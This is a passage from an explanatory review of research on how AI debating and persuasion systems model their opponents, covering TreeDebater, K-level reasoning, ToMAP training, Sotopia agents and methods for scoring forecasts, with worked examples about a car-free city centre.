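Wrong beliefs did more harm in a cooperative game, where two agents compare lists of friends to find the one person they both know. GPT-4o-mini succeeded 68.8% of the time without supplied beliefs, 70.4% with BEDA and only 33.3% with random beliefs. Random beliefs did not lower GPT-4's score, which was 75.0% without beliefs, 75.1% with random ones and 82.5% with BEDA. MindDial, an earlier system that puts all its estimated beliefs into the prompt, reached 76.0% with GPT-4. BEDA's higher score suggests that selecting beliefs helps, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

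The third test, a negotiation between campsite neighbours over food, water and firewood, is the closest to a debate. BEDA gave the language model one piece of common ground and one fact that only its own side knew. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, BEDA got better deals on average than the other methods. A debater could use both kinds of fact in one speech by granting that the shops' margins are thin and then bringing in the survey.

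### Rehearsing the exchange

A fact can be true and new to the opponent and still invite a devastating reply. Before a debate, TreeDebater, the debating system of Wang and colleagues, builds a "rehearsal tree" for each claim it might make. The claim is at the top, the objections it might meet are on the level below, and possible answers to those objections are on the level below that. Two small language models score how strongly each argument attacks the one directly above it and supports the one two levels up, which belongs to the same side. The system then works upwards from the bottom of the tree to calculate each argument's strength:

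*f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) − *γ* · max over *y* of *f*ₖ₋₁(*y*)

Here *f*₀(*x*) is the score of argument *x* before anyone replies, *y* ranges over the possible replies to *x*, and *k* is the number of further replies the system considers. The discount *γ* allows for the chance that nobody continues the exchange. Taking the maximum assumes that the opponent will find the strongest reply available. Chess programs make a similar assumption.

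Suppose *γ* is 0.8 and the debater is considering the claim that most shoppers do not drive, which scores 0.8 by itself. The opponent could reply that drivers spend more per visit (0.6) or that the survey covered only the summer (0.4). If the debater looks one reply ahead, it subtracts *γ* times the stronger reply's score, so the claim is worth 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.

Now suppose the debater has a good answer to the objection about spending, which is to offer a one-year trial (0.5), but only a weak answer to the objection about summer (0.1). Looking two replies ahead, the objection about spending falls to 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20, while the one about summer falls only to 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.32. The objection about summer, which looked weaker at first, is now the stronger one, so the claim is worth 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.54. The debater should use its remaining preparation time to find out when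 the survey took place.

During the debate, TreeDebater records claims in a "debate flow tree" and uses it to identify its possible moves: proposing a new claim, reinforcing an old one, attacking an opposing claim or rebutting an attack. It then searches the rehearsal trees for material on each move, with *k* set by the number of rounds left, and a language model writes the speech. The rehearsal trees contained a similar claim for more than half of the possible moves.

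The strength scores are rough. Wang and colleagues trained the two scoring models on human ratings from Kialo, a website where people build trees of arguments for and against a proposition. The models labelled each argument as having high, medium or no impact, and were right 67% of the time for supporting arguments and 72% for attacks. Because the formula takes the strongest reply, one overrated objection can make a good claim look weak.

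### Did rehearsal win over audiences?

Wang and colleagues compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, a system that does not rehearse the opponent's replies. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave Agent4Debate four components, which search for evidence, analyse the dispute, write the speech and review the draft. Agent4Debate was a strong rival, scoring an average of 1.78 out of 3 points from human judges in 30 Chinese-language debates against experienced human debaters, who averaged 1.22.

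Agent4Debate seems to benefit more from evidence than from strategy. Zhang and colleagues had the full system debate versions of itself that each lacked one component, and a language model judged the debates. The full system scored 2.12 out of 3 points against the version that could not search, but only 1.76 against the version without the analyser.

For the comparison with TreeDebater, Wang and colleagues recruited 212 people. In the full debates, three listeners voted on the motion before and after hearing both sides, and the systems swapped sides for a second debate on the same motion. The table shows the share of votes that moved towards each system's side:

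| Language model behind both systems | Motions | TreeDebater | Agent4Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 46% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 40% | 30% |

The difference with Gemini is large but comes from only four motions. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Agent4Debate. Its speeches, especially the closing ones, ran over time, and the researchers cut the recordings at the limit, while TreeDebater had a component that fitted each speech to the time available. With DeepSeek, listeners rated TreeDebater's rebuttals and closing speeches as slightly less persuasive than Agent4Debate's. On four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won regardless of which system argued for it.

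A second comparison held the earlier part of the debate fixed and asked people to choose between two versions of the next speech. With Gemini, they preferred TreeDebater's version 45% of the time and Agent4Debate's 28%. With DeepSeek, the figures were 50% and 20%. The rest were ties. This is better evidence that TreeDebater chose good moves, because both systems faced the same situation. However, one listener called a TreeDebater rebuttal "too mean", and another complained that it picked apart every detail of the other side's case.

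Neither comparison shows how much the rehearsal tree contributed, because some of TreeDebater's lead may have come from its simulated audience. Wang and colleagues did run the system without its trees, but they measured only which kinds of move it chose, not how people voted. Without the flow tree, its moves became less varied. The complete system often returned to its own earlier claims, as human experts do, while Agent4Debate mostly used its rebuttals to respond to the latest speech.

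### Predicting the reply in a separate call

TreeDebater prepares for the strongest reply, but a particular opponent may never make it. In K-level reasoning, a player instead tries to predict what the other party will do. The idea comes from economics experiments. In one version, players choose numbers between 1 and 100, and whoever is closest to 0.8 times the average wins. Someone who expects the others to average 50 will choose 40, and someone who expects the others to reason that way will choose 32.

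Each level is numbered one higher than the matching order of theory of mind, so a level-1 player, who makes no prediction about the other players, is at order 0, and a level-2 player is at order 1.

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a prompting method. For each opponent, a fresh model call receives the public record of that opponent's past moves and chooses the next move as if it were that opponent. A final call receives these predictions and chooses the player's own move. At level 3, the calls that play the opponents must also receive predictions, so the number of calls grows quickly. In a debate, level 2 would use one call to read the transcript and write the opponent's next speech, then give that speech to the call that writes the debater's own.

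GPT-4 played the number game with each of several methods against seven kinds of opponent. With level-2 reasoning, which used separate calls to predict the others' choices, it won 65% of rounds on average. It won 40% when a single prompt asked it to predict the others' choices and then make its own, about the same as the 42% it averaged with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Its predictions were also more accurate with separate calls, starting from the first round.

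This seems to count against having a debater write its notes and its reply in one response. But the prediction in this game is a number, which can be passed from one call to another without losing anything, unlike a summary of an argument. The advantage was smaller in settings with more conversation. In a negotiation over fruit and vegetables, level-2 reasoning won 59% of games, and each of the two single-call methods won 54%. In role-played social situations, level-2 reasoning made no statistically significant difference for GPT-4o, but it raised the overall score of Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, from 2.98 to 3.52. A developer could still reasonably try a separate prediction call in a debate.

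Deeper reasoning helped only against opponents who also reasoned more deeply. Moving from level 2 to level 3 raised the win rate against level-2 players from 52% to 60%, but lowered it against players with a plain prompt from 82% to 77%. That drop is only slight evidence of harm, but it fits the logic of the game, since a player who credits simple opponents with clever reasoning will choose a number that is too low. A debater can make the same mistake by answering a subtle objection that its opponent never thought of.

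### Imagining the worst reply in private

A third way to look ahead is for the model to imagine one very damaging reply and plan for it before speaking. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Decoupling Thought from Speech*, tested this in three-agent debates about crises such as a power blackout. Each agent defended its own doctrine. For instance, one prioritized the survival of a network's most important parts, and another refused to sacrifice anyone as a means to an end.

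Before each speech, a private planner combines the two rivals' claims into the most damaging counterargument it can construct. It then retrieves relevant passages from its own doctrine and writes a short plan specifying which rival claim to target and whether to counter it, concede it or change the subject. A separate model call, which cannot look up the doctrine, writes the speech. The plan appears at the end of that call's prompt, where a model is more likely to follow it.

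The researchers ran 90 debates under each of three conditions, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and introduced sudden bad news partway through. A language model scored the arguments from 0 to 1 and recorded severe drops in quality, meaning falls of at least 0.20 after the news:

| Condition | Average quality | Debates with a severe drop |
|---|---|---|
| No private planning | 0.694 | 75 of 90 |
| Private planning without retrieved doctrine | 0.688 | 72 of 90 |
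| Private planning with retrieved doctrine | 0.822 | 4 of 90 |

Imagining the worst reply had no measurable effect by itself. Masłowski and Chudziak conclude that the retrieved doctrine caused the improvement. Their experiment cannot show whether the imagined reply contributed to it, because no condition gave the planner the doctrine without asking it to imagine an objection. The speech-writing call could also retrieve doctrine in the other two conditions but not in the successful one, where its prompt may have been less cluttered as a result.

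The scores are also uncertain. The judge's scores correlated only weakly with human ratings of the same arguments (*r* = 0.376) and differed from them by 0.188 on average, nearly the size of a "severe" drop. Such noise would not easily explain a fall from 75 cases to 4, but the judge may have preferred speeches that stayed close to the doctrine. The practical lesson for a debater is to look up evidence against the objections it imagines. Agent4Debate's dependence on its search component supports this too.

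### What a prediction is worth

A debater that plans for the worst reply hardly needs an opponent model, since it prepares for the same reply whoever it faces. Suppose the debater in favour of the car-free centre has time for one more argument. Argument A uses the survey to show that most customers do not drive. Argument B proposes a one-year trial and a check on the shops' takings. The opponent will reply either that drivers spend the most or that the city's figures are unreliable. The debater estimates how good its position would be after each exchange, from 0 to 1:

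| Argument | "Drivers spend the most" | "The city's figures are unreliable" |
|---|---|---|
| A: the survey | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B: the trial | 0.55 | 0.50 |

At worst, A is worth 0.30 and B is worth 0.50, so a cautious debater chooses B. A debater with an opponent model can instead calculate an expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the opponent talks about drivers, then:

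A: 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

B: 0.55*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.05*p*

A is better when 0.35*p* is greater than 0.2, which means when *p* is above about 0.57.

Suppose the opponent has mentioned drivers' spending twice and has never questioned a figure, so the debater sets *p* at 0.8. A is then worth 0.62 and B, the cautious choice, is worth 0.54, so choosing A gains 0.08 if the estimate is right. But if the opponent has been saving its attack on the figures for the end and the true probability is 0.3, A is worth only 0.42 and B is worth 0.515. Choosing A then loses 0.095, slightly more than it gains when the estimate is right.

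We can use the same numbers to calculate how accurate predictions must be to be worth using. Suppose the two replies are equally common and the debater predicts each of them correctly with probability *q*. It chooses A when it expects the point about drivers and B when it expects the attack on the figures. Its average result is 0.425 + 0.175*q*, while always choosing B gives 0.525. A debater that is right 90% of the time averages 0.58. One that is right half the time averages 0.51 and would do better to always choose B. Using predictions is better only when they are right more than about 57% of the time. Other payoffs would give a different threshold.

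A perfect prediction would raise the average to 0.60, which is 0.075 more than always choosing B. The debater could ask a question that reveals the opponent's next move, such as "Do you accept the survey's figures?", but only if the lost speaking time would lower the average by no more than 0.075. If no answer could change the debater's choice of argument, the question is not worth asking for this purpose.

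Argumentation researchers raised these problems before language models could debate. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, observed that their field lacked clear formal reasons why an opponent model might be useful. Hadoux and Hunter (2017), in *Strategic Sequences of Arguments for Persuasion Using Decision Trees*, represented a dialogue as a tree of possible moves and compared several rules for choosing a move when the speaker's model of the listener might be inaccurate.

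A simple compromise is to mix the two calculations according to how much the debater trusts its opponent model. If the expected value gets a weight of *w* and the worst case a weight of 1 − *w*, and *p* is still 0.8, then A scores 0.3 + 0.32*w* and B scores 0.5 + 0.04*w*. The debater should choose A only if *w* is above about 0.71. A low *w* makes sense early in a debate, when the notes are mostly guesses, and it can rise once the opponent has made a few of the predicted replies.

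A developer can ask for this comparison in the private notes:

> Name your two best arguments. For each, write the two replies this opponent is most likely to give and quote the words in the transcript that make you expect them. Give each reply a probability, and rate how strong your position would be after it from 0 to 1. Choose the argument with the higher expected value. If you have no quotation to support a probability, choose the argument whose worst outcome is better.

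The model's numbers will be guesses, so a difference of a few hundredths should not decide which argument to use. Writing out the replies is probably more useful, because it may reveal one that the debater cannot answer.

The ratings can also come from simulation. The procedure in *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) drafts several replies, continues the conversation from each one for a few turns with a simulated user, and scores every branch. It uses the scores to build a training dataset, but a debater could run the same simulation before each speech if it had the time. The simulated user would have to resemble the real opponent, because if it were easier to persuade, the debater would choose arguments that work only in the simulation.

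## Training a model to use what it infers about the opponent

A model can also learn from simulated conversations which arguments work, so that it no longer has to simulate anything before it speaks. Han, Liu and You (2026) trained models this way in *ToMAP*. They had a persuader model discuss a disputed claim with a persuadee model, and rewarded the persuader when the persuadee's agreement rose. The persuader also received a list of counterclaims and an estimate of how far the persuadee accepted each one. They also ran the same training without this information, and gave the information to models not trained to use it.

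### Counterclaims and the attitude classifier

The persuader writes its own list of counterclaims. Its prompt contains the opposite of the claim it is defending, and it must list ten reasons why another debater would support that opposing claim, strongest first. Each reason must be a complete argument in one sentence. ToMAP uses three by default.

This prompt contains no part of the conversation, so the list does not depend on who the opponent is. Han and colleagues checked the lists by asking three persuadee models for their own reasons on the same topics. The models' reasons and the listed ones were about 74% similar on a measure of sentence meaning. Han and colleagues did not report how similar two unrelated reasons on the same topic would be, so it is hard to tell whether 74% is high.

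A separate classifier takes the conversation and one counterclaim and predicts how this particular persuadee would rate the counterclaim on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". An existing text encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, and a small neural network turns those into a rating. To train the network, Han and colleagues saved conversations from a run without opponent information and asked the persuadee for its opinion of each counterclaim at each stage. This produced about 25,000 training examples.

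They built the classifier because prompting a language model for the same ratings worked badly:

| Method | Exactly right | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 21.65% | 3.86 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 39.69% | 2.27 |
| Classifier | 59.57% | 1.62 |

The last column shows the average squared distance from the true rating, so large misses count heavily. The five ratings were equally common in this test, so answering "neutral" every time would have given an error of 2.0. GPT-4o's error was higher than that, and the classifier's was only somewhat lower.

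The persuader's prompt begins with the counterclaims and their ratings, along with a warning not to accept the counterclaims. In a debate about the US vice presidency, the prompt listed the persuadee's agreement as 8 out of 8 for the claim that the vice president supports the president and represents the country at ceremonies. Agreement was only 4 out of 8 for the claim about the casting vote in the Senate, which suggests that the persuader could more easily start with that claim.

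### How the reward is calculated

After each of its replies, the persuadee rates the claim from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree). Language models sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite, so Han and colleagues ask about both and combine the two ratings, *s*, into a balanced agreement score:

*S* = 0.5 + [*s*(claim) − *s*(opposite)] / 8

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a persuadee that agrees with everything scores 0.5. If the persuadee partly disagrees that the city should close its centre to cars (a rating of 1) and partly agrees that it should not (a rating of 3), *S* is 0.5 + (1 − 3)/8 = 0.25. If the next argument makes the persuadee neutral on both statements (ratings of 2), *S* rises to 0.5. The change in *S* over a whole conversation is the agreement shift, which the tables below give in percentage points.

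The reward for one turn divides the change in *S* by the largest change that was possible in that direction:

- if agreement rose: *r* = (*S*_after − *S*_before) / (1 − *S*_before)
- if agreement fell: *r* = (*S*_after − *S*_before) / *S*_before

In the example, the reward is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. The same gain of 0.25 would receive a reward of 1 if it took the persuadee from 0.75 to complete agreement, because Han and colleagues regard the last doubts as the hardest to remove. A drop from 0.25 to 0.125 would bring a penalty of 0.5, which is larger than the 0.33 reward even though the drop is half the size of the gain.

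Smaller terms in the reward penalise badly formatted replies, arguments longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and arguments that repeat earlier ones. Han and colleagues reward each turn separately because they found training on whole conversations difficult. As a result, a question that only sets up a later argument gets no reward unless it immediately changes the persuadee's rating.

A small laboratory could run this training. It took roughly 22 hours on five workstation graphics cards, with 200 steps of about 400 seconds each.

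### Results against three persuadees

Han and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, always against Qwen2.5-7B as the persuadee. They then tested them on that persuadee and on two others that the persuaders had never met. The training topics came from ChangeMyView (CMV), a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. The tests added topics from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic and from args.me, a collection of arguments from debate websites. Each side spoke three times. The table shows agreement shifts, with bold type where plain reinforcement learning beat ToMAP:

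| Persuadee and topics | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, plain RL | Qwen, ToMAP | Llama, untrained | Llama, plain RL | Llama, ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CMV | 12.75 | 17.42 | 23.01 | 14.40 | 21.34 | 26.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Anthropic | 5.66 | 12.92 | 15.82 | 7.42 | 16.40 | 23.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, args.me | 6.90 | 13.77 | 18.75 | 8.40 | 19.34 | 20.96 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, CMV | 4.97 | **12.15** | 10.77 | 7.56 | **19.16** | 17.57 |
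| Llama 3.1-8B, Anthropic | 7.09 | **13.59** | 12.10 | 8.78 | 16.21 | 18.16 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, args.me | 4.09 | **12.89** | 10.89 | 7.22 | 17.62 | 20.84 |
| Phi-4, CMV | 19.44 | 16.28 | 20.93 | 18.86 | 25.69 | 31.64 |
| Phi-4, Anthropic | 23.24 | 16.84 | 22.79 | 18.75 | 30.27 | 32.42 |
| Phi-4, args.me | 21.74 | 15.51 | 22.25 | 19.97 | **29.87** | 27.00 |
| Average | 11.76 | 14.60 | 17.48 | 12.37 | 21.76 | 24.35 |

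ToMAP outperformed plain reinforcement learning in 13 of 18 comparisons. Han and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.14%, but their results work out to about 20% for the Qwen persuader and 12% for the Llama persuader. For Llama, most of the total gain came from plain reinforcement learning. Llama trained without opponent information also did better than Qwen trained with it, so the choice of base model mattered more than the opponent information.

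The benefit depended on which model the Qwen persuader was trying to persuade. Against Llama 3.1-8B, it did worse with ToMAP on all three sets of topics, perhaps because the classifier had been trained only on Qwen2.5-7B's opinions. Against Microsoft's Phi-4, plain reinforcement learning left the persuader less persuasive than it had been before training, while ToMAP left it half a point more persuasive.

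In another test with larger persuadees, opponent information raised the Qwen persuader's average from 7.7 to 12.1 against Qwen3-Next-80B but made no difference against GPT-4o-mini (10.9 without it, 10.8 with it).

Even so, the trained Qwen model scored higher on average than GPT-4o (12.54) and about the same as two much larger untrained models, Gemma-3-27B (17.27) and DeepSeek-R1 (17.02). Fine-tuning on conversations in which the untrained model had succeeded hardly helped, with Qwen scoring 12.49 and Llama 12.68.

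### The same information without training

A developer who only writes prompts would want to know whether the counterclaims and ratings help a model that has had no such training. Han and colleagues gave them to five untrained models. As a comparison, they also tried a prompt that asked for longer and more careful thought but said nothing about the opponent. These are average agreement shifts against Qwen2.5-7B:

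| Persuader | No addition | Prompt for longer thought | Opponent information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.44 | 8.73 | 8.18 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.92 | 12.58 | 13.26 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 8.31 | 9.19 | 9.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.40 | 11.46 | 11.32 |
| GPT-4o | 10.17 | 12.10 | 11.69 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with ToMAP | 14.47 | not tested | 19.19 |

The five untrained models averaged 10.05 with no addition, 10.81 with the prompt for longer thought and 10.80 with information about the opponent's likely views. On average, the opponent information helped no more than asking for longer thought. Gemma and Llama did slightly better with it than with longer thought and the other three did slightly worse, but these differences are too small to mean much. Han and colleagues report two different averages, 8.73 and 9.39, for what appears to be the same test of Qwen2.5-3B with longer thought.

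The trained model scored 19.19 with the counterclaims and ratings and 14.47 without them. The lower score is about the same as the 14.70 that a model trained by plain reinforcement learning averaged against the same persuadee. ToMAP's whole advantage therefore depended on the model having this information, and the training had not made it a better arguer in general.

### Which part of the opponent model mattered

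Han and colleagues also trained one persuader with the counterclaims but no ratings, and another with the persuadee's true ratings, which they obtained by asking it after every turn:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | CMV | Anthropic | args.me | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 17.42 | 12.92 | 13.77 | 14.70 |
| Counterclaims only | 15.57 | 9.55 | 10.45 | 11.86 |
| Counterclaims and predicted ratings (ToMAP) | 23.01 | 15.82 | 18.75 | 19.19 |
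| Counterclaims and true ratings | 23.57 | 17.05 | 17.65 | 19.42 |

Giving the persuader only counterclaims worked worse than giving it no information about the opponent. Perhaps it spent its short speeches refuting objections that the persuadee did not hold, or reminded the persuadee of reasons to disagree. The same counterclaims were useful when the persuader also had ratings showing which objections were firm.

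True ratings were hardly better than predicted ones, which is odd because the classifier was exactly right only about 60% of the time. A persuader may need only a rough idea of which objection is weakest, or any set of numbers might have helped by making the persuader concentrate on one objection. Training with random ratings would have distinguished these explanations, much as Li and colleagues' random beliefs did in the burglar game, but Han and colleagues did not try this.

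ToMAP's advantage grew in longer conversations. When each side spoke ten times, the persuader trained by plain reinforcement learning stopped improving after the first few turns and then declined. By the tenth turn, it had lost nearly all of its lead over the untrained model, and ToMAP was 10.64 points ahead of it and 11.86 ahead of the untrained model.

Repetition may explain part of this. Late in training, the plain version repeated up to 12% of its eight-token sequences from one turn to the next. Both versions with counterclaims kept repetition low, so the list of objections seems to have given them new points to make. But the version without ratings was the least persuasive of the trained models, so varying the argument evidently isn't enough if it addresses the wrong objections. The full version's private notes grew longer as training went on, while its public arguments stayed the same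 length.

GPT-4o labelled the argumentative strategies in the conversations. Compared with the untrained model, ToMAP more often started from common ground, answered objections in advance, and won agreement to a mild point before moving to a stronger one. It used somewhat more evidence and relied less on rhetoric, authority and appeals to what other people do. Han and colleagues did not report how often a model trained with plain reinforcement learning used these strategies, so the change may have come from the training rather than the opponent information.

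The labels are also applied loosely. One ToMAP sample lists stress, burnout and a lack of creativity as harms of putting productivity above everything else, and this counts as an appeal to evidence although it gives no source or figure.

### Why the result may not carry over to people

The persuadees were language models prompted to disagree. Their starting agreement averaged between 18% and 33%, depending on the model and the topics. Such a model has nothing at stake and may be persuaded by reasons that would not persuade a person. The same persuader can also get very different results from different models. When ToMAP argued to the three persuadees that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment and hurt small businesses, Qwen2.5-7B moved 37.5 points towards the claim, Phi-4 did not move, and Llama 3.1-8B cited studies against the claim and moved 25 points away.

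To check the persuadee's ratings, Han and colleagues had human experts read 100 conversations, 20 for each of the five possible final ratings, and guess the persuadee's final attitude. The experts' guesses matched the persuadee's own rating 78% of the time, and the agreement was 0.725 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the ratings reflected what the persuadee had said in the conversation. The check did not test whether the same arguments would have persuaded the experts.

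The untrained models in the comparison also date from 2024 and early 2025, so a current model might make better use of a list of objections without special training.

### Learning from conversations that went well

Earlier work with a different kind of training, *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), found that prompting alone did help. It used Sotopia, a collection of role-played situations in which two agents have private goals. In one example, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. A prompt asked the agent to write down both parties' mental states and then, in a second step, to speak.

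To train their agent, ToMA, Hwang and colleagues had a model write two descriptions of the mental states at a point in a conversation and two remarks for each description. They continued the conversation from each remark for up to four turns with a simulated partner, and another language model scored how well both agents had achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. They then fine-tuned ToMA on the pairs of description and remark that averaged at least 9, or on the best pair if none did. ToMAP's fine-tuning baseline was less selective, accepting any conversation in which agreement had risen, which may be why ToMA's fine-tuning worked better.

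These are the scores for reaching goals in Sotopia's harder situations:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 | 6.24 |
| Prompt for notes on mental states | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 | 6.67 |
| Fine-tuned on remarks only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on notes only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on both (ToMA) | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 | not tested |

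The prompt raised all four models' scores by 0.31 to 0.60 points. For the three models that Hwang and colleagues trained, the prompt helped about as much as fine-tuning on successful remarks. Training on both notes and remarks added another 0.46 to 0.88 points.

The disagreement with ToMAP is smaller than it looks. Hwang and colleagues did not compare against a prompt for longer thought. Without that comparison, ToMAP's untrained models also seem to improve slightly, by 0.75 points on average. In Sotopia, an agent also does well by finding a compromise rather than by winning, because the scores in the table average the success of both agents, which were copies of the same model. When Hwang and colleagues paired the trained 3B agent with untrained partners of four sizes and scored only its own goal, it scored higher than the prompted version with two partners and lower with the other two.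 The trained 7B agent scored higher with three partners and practically tied with the fourth.

The two studies do agree about long conversations. In Sotopia, the untrained model's score fell as the turn limit rose from 5 to 20, often because the model kept repeating one argument. The prompted model's score began to fall beyond 15 turns, while ToMA's kept rising.

### Prompting newer models

Tests from 2026 suggest that the benefit of prompting depends on what the prompt asks the model to infer. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *A Thousand Faces*, compared three ways of prompting a DeepSeek model to persuade. It argued directly, planned from the persuadee's inferred beliefs and desires, or adjusted its arguments to a running estimate of the persuadee's stance. The persuadees were 1,000 invented people with detailed backgrounds, played by three different language models. A conversation counted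 as a success only if the persuadee explicitly accepted the claim with no condition left unmet:

| Model playing the persuadee | Direct | Inferred beliefs and desires | Estimated stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19.53% | 21.53% | 37.43% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.23% | 34.53% | 48.93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4.90% | 6.07% | 9.97% |

On three older benchmarks with simpler persuadees, inferring beliefs and desires made no difference on average and lowered the success rate in five of nine comparisons, while estimating the persuadee's stance raised it in all nine. This fits ToMAP's finding that a list of objections did not help until the persuader also knew how far the persuadee accepted each one. However, the two methods are adaptations of larger systems and differ in more than what they infer. Zhuang and colleagues did not test a prompt asking the model to think longer, either.

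A correct description of someone's beliefs can fail to suggest a good argument if it leaves out the experiences behind them. For example, two people find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend, but one remembers a leaking tent and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. Offering a better tent may win over the first, but the second needs to hear that somebody else will organise the trip.

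In negotiation, models seem to have the right beliefs but fail to act on them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a buyer that correctly identified what mattered most to a seller before either side made an offer. By the middle of a negotiation, models that had information about the other side scored above roughly 0.7 on belief accuracy. They still bargained mostly by making small adjustments to the offers on the table, and did not look for trades that would suit both sides.

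Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that training can close this gap. They had a small, 4-billion-parameter model infer what the other side wanted, act, and then predict the other side's next action. Writing out these steps helped only after training. In every negotiation setting, training the model to imitate examples that included the reasoning worked better than training it on the actions alone. Accurate predictions of the other side's next action correlated with good outcomes, but accurate inferences about its preferences did not. This is another reason for a debater's notes to include a prediction of the opponent's next reply.

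Such training can also hurt performance in situations it doesn't cover. When Hua and colleagues trained the model only to schedule meetings, its score for haggling over prices fell from 0.318 to 0.167. A debater trained to persuade one kind of listener could likewise become less persuasive to another, as the Qwen persuader did with Phi-4.

There is less evidence from real people. In Ma and colleagues' test with six volunteers, judges found GPT-5 with a chain-of-thought prompt more persuasive than plain GPT-5 in 38.8% of comparisons and less persuasive in 32.2%. The difference was not statistically significant. In *ARGUS*, a language model playing a sceptical reader rated GPT-5-mini's arguments 7.75 out of 10 with the full pipeline and 7.35 with a plain request. However, the pipeline's web searches and revisions may account for the difference.

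The two estimates that did best in these studies were the opponent's current degree of agreement and its next move. The example prompts for the car debate already ask how firmly the opponent holds each counterclaim and how it is likely to reply, so a developer who cannot train a model only needs to have the debater keep these estimates up to date in later rounds:

> Note whether the opponent gave the reply you predicted. If a firmness rating has changed since the last round, quote the words that changed it. If your last argument changed nothing, do not repeat it.

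## Checking whether the inferred beliefs are right

A debater can revise its notes after every round and still be wrong about its opponent. If it notes that the opponent cares most about the shops, it may have worked that out from the transcript, repeated what people usually say about car-free centres, or assumed that the opponent shares its own concerns. The note could look the same in each case. Winning the debate doesn't show that the note is right either, because the motion may have been easy to defend.

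Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, divide the path from evidence to result into links that a researcher can test one at a time. In a debate, the main links are:

- the history, meaning everything both sides have said so far
- the forecast of what the opponent will say next
- the choice of an argument in light of that forecast
- the outcome, meaning how well the argument does

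Any of these can go wrong even when the others don't. A debater may correctly expect an attack on its figures and then choose an argument made up of more figures. Another may expect the wrong objection but happen to choose an argument that answers the real one.

### A game in which the opponent's beliefs are known

Nobody can look up a debating opponent's real beliefs, so Xie and colleagues used programmed opponents in a game of hide-and-seek. Two players each choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. Each game lasted 50 rounds, so scores could range from −50 to 50.

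Some opponents followed simple habits, such as win-stay/lose-shift, which repeats a choice that has just won and changes one that has just lost. Others estimated what the player would do next, and the more sophisticated of these also modelled how the player was learning about them. For every opponent that made estimates, the researchers could read directly from the program, in each round, the opponent's estimate of how likely the player was to choose a given place and the opponent's own probability of choosing it.

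One experiment used something close to a theory-of-mind prompt. The model had to name the opponent's strategy, predict the opponent's next move, state the best reply and then play, instead of only giving a move. Against an opponent that reasoned at order 2, this prompt raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points per match. Its score as seeker rose by only 1.7 points, which could be chance.

With a similar prompt, Qwen2.5-32B did much worse against the simple win-stay/lose-shift opponent, dropping 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider. This comparison used older runs with somewhat different settings, and one version of the hider's prompt described the opponent's move wrongly. But the seeker's prompt did not contain that mistake, and the seeker's drop was nearly as large.

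A separate check on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, shows how such a prompt can fail. The model's answers had all the right parts in the right order, and it always played the move it had named as best. That move suited its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider but in only 394 as seeker, although a seeker just has to go where it expects the opponent to be. In both roles, the model seems to have favoured the place where it did not expect the opponent to be.

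### Measuring a forecast

Xie and colleagues score forecasts by mean squared error, the measure that Han and colleagues used for ToMAP's attitude classifier:

error = average of (forecast − true probability)²

Suppose a model forecasts how likely its opponent is to go left in three rounds:

| Round | True probability | Model's forecast | Squared error | Squared error of always saying 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
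| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.073 | 0.020 |

A seeker can play well using inaccurate forecasts, or badly using forecasts with a small error. The model's forecasts fall on the correct side of 0.5 every time, so a seeker who followed them would always make the best choice. But they are so overconfident that a constant guess of 0.5 has a much lower error. A forecast of 0.48 in round 1, by contrast, would have an error of only 0.014 but would send the seeker to the wrong place.

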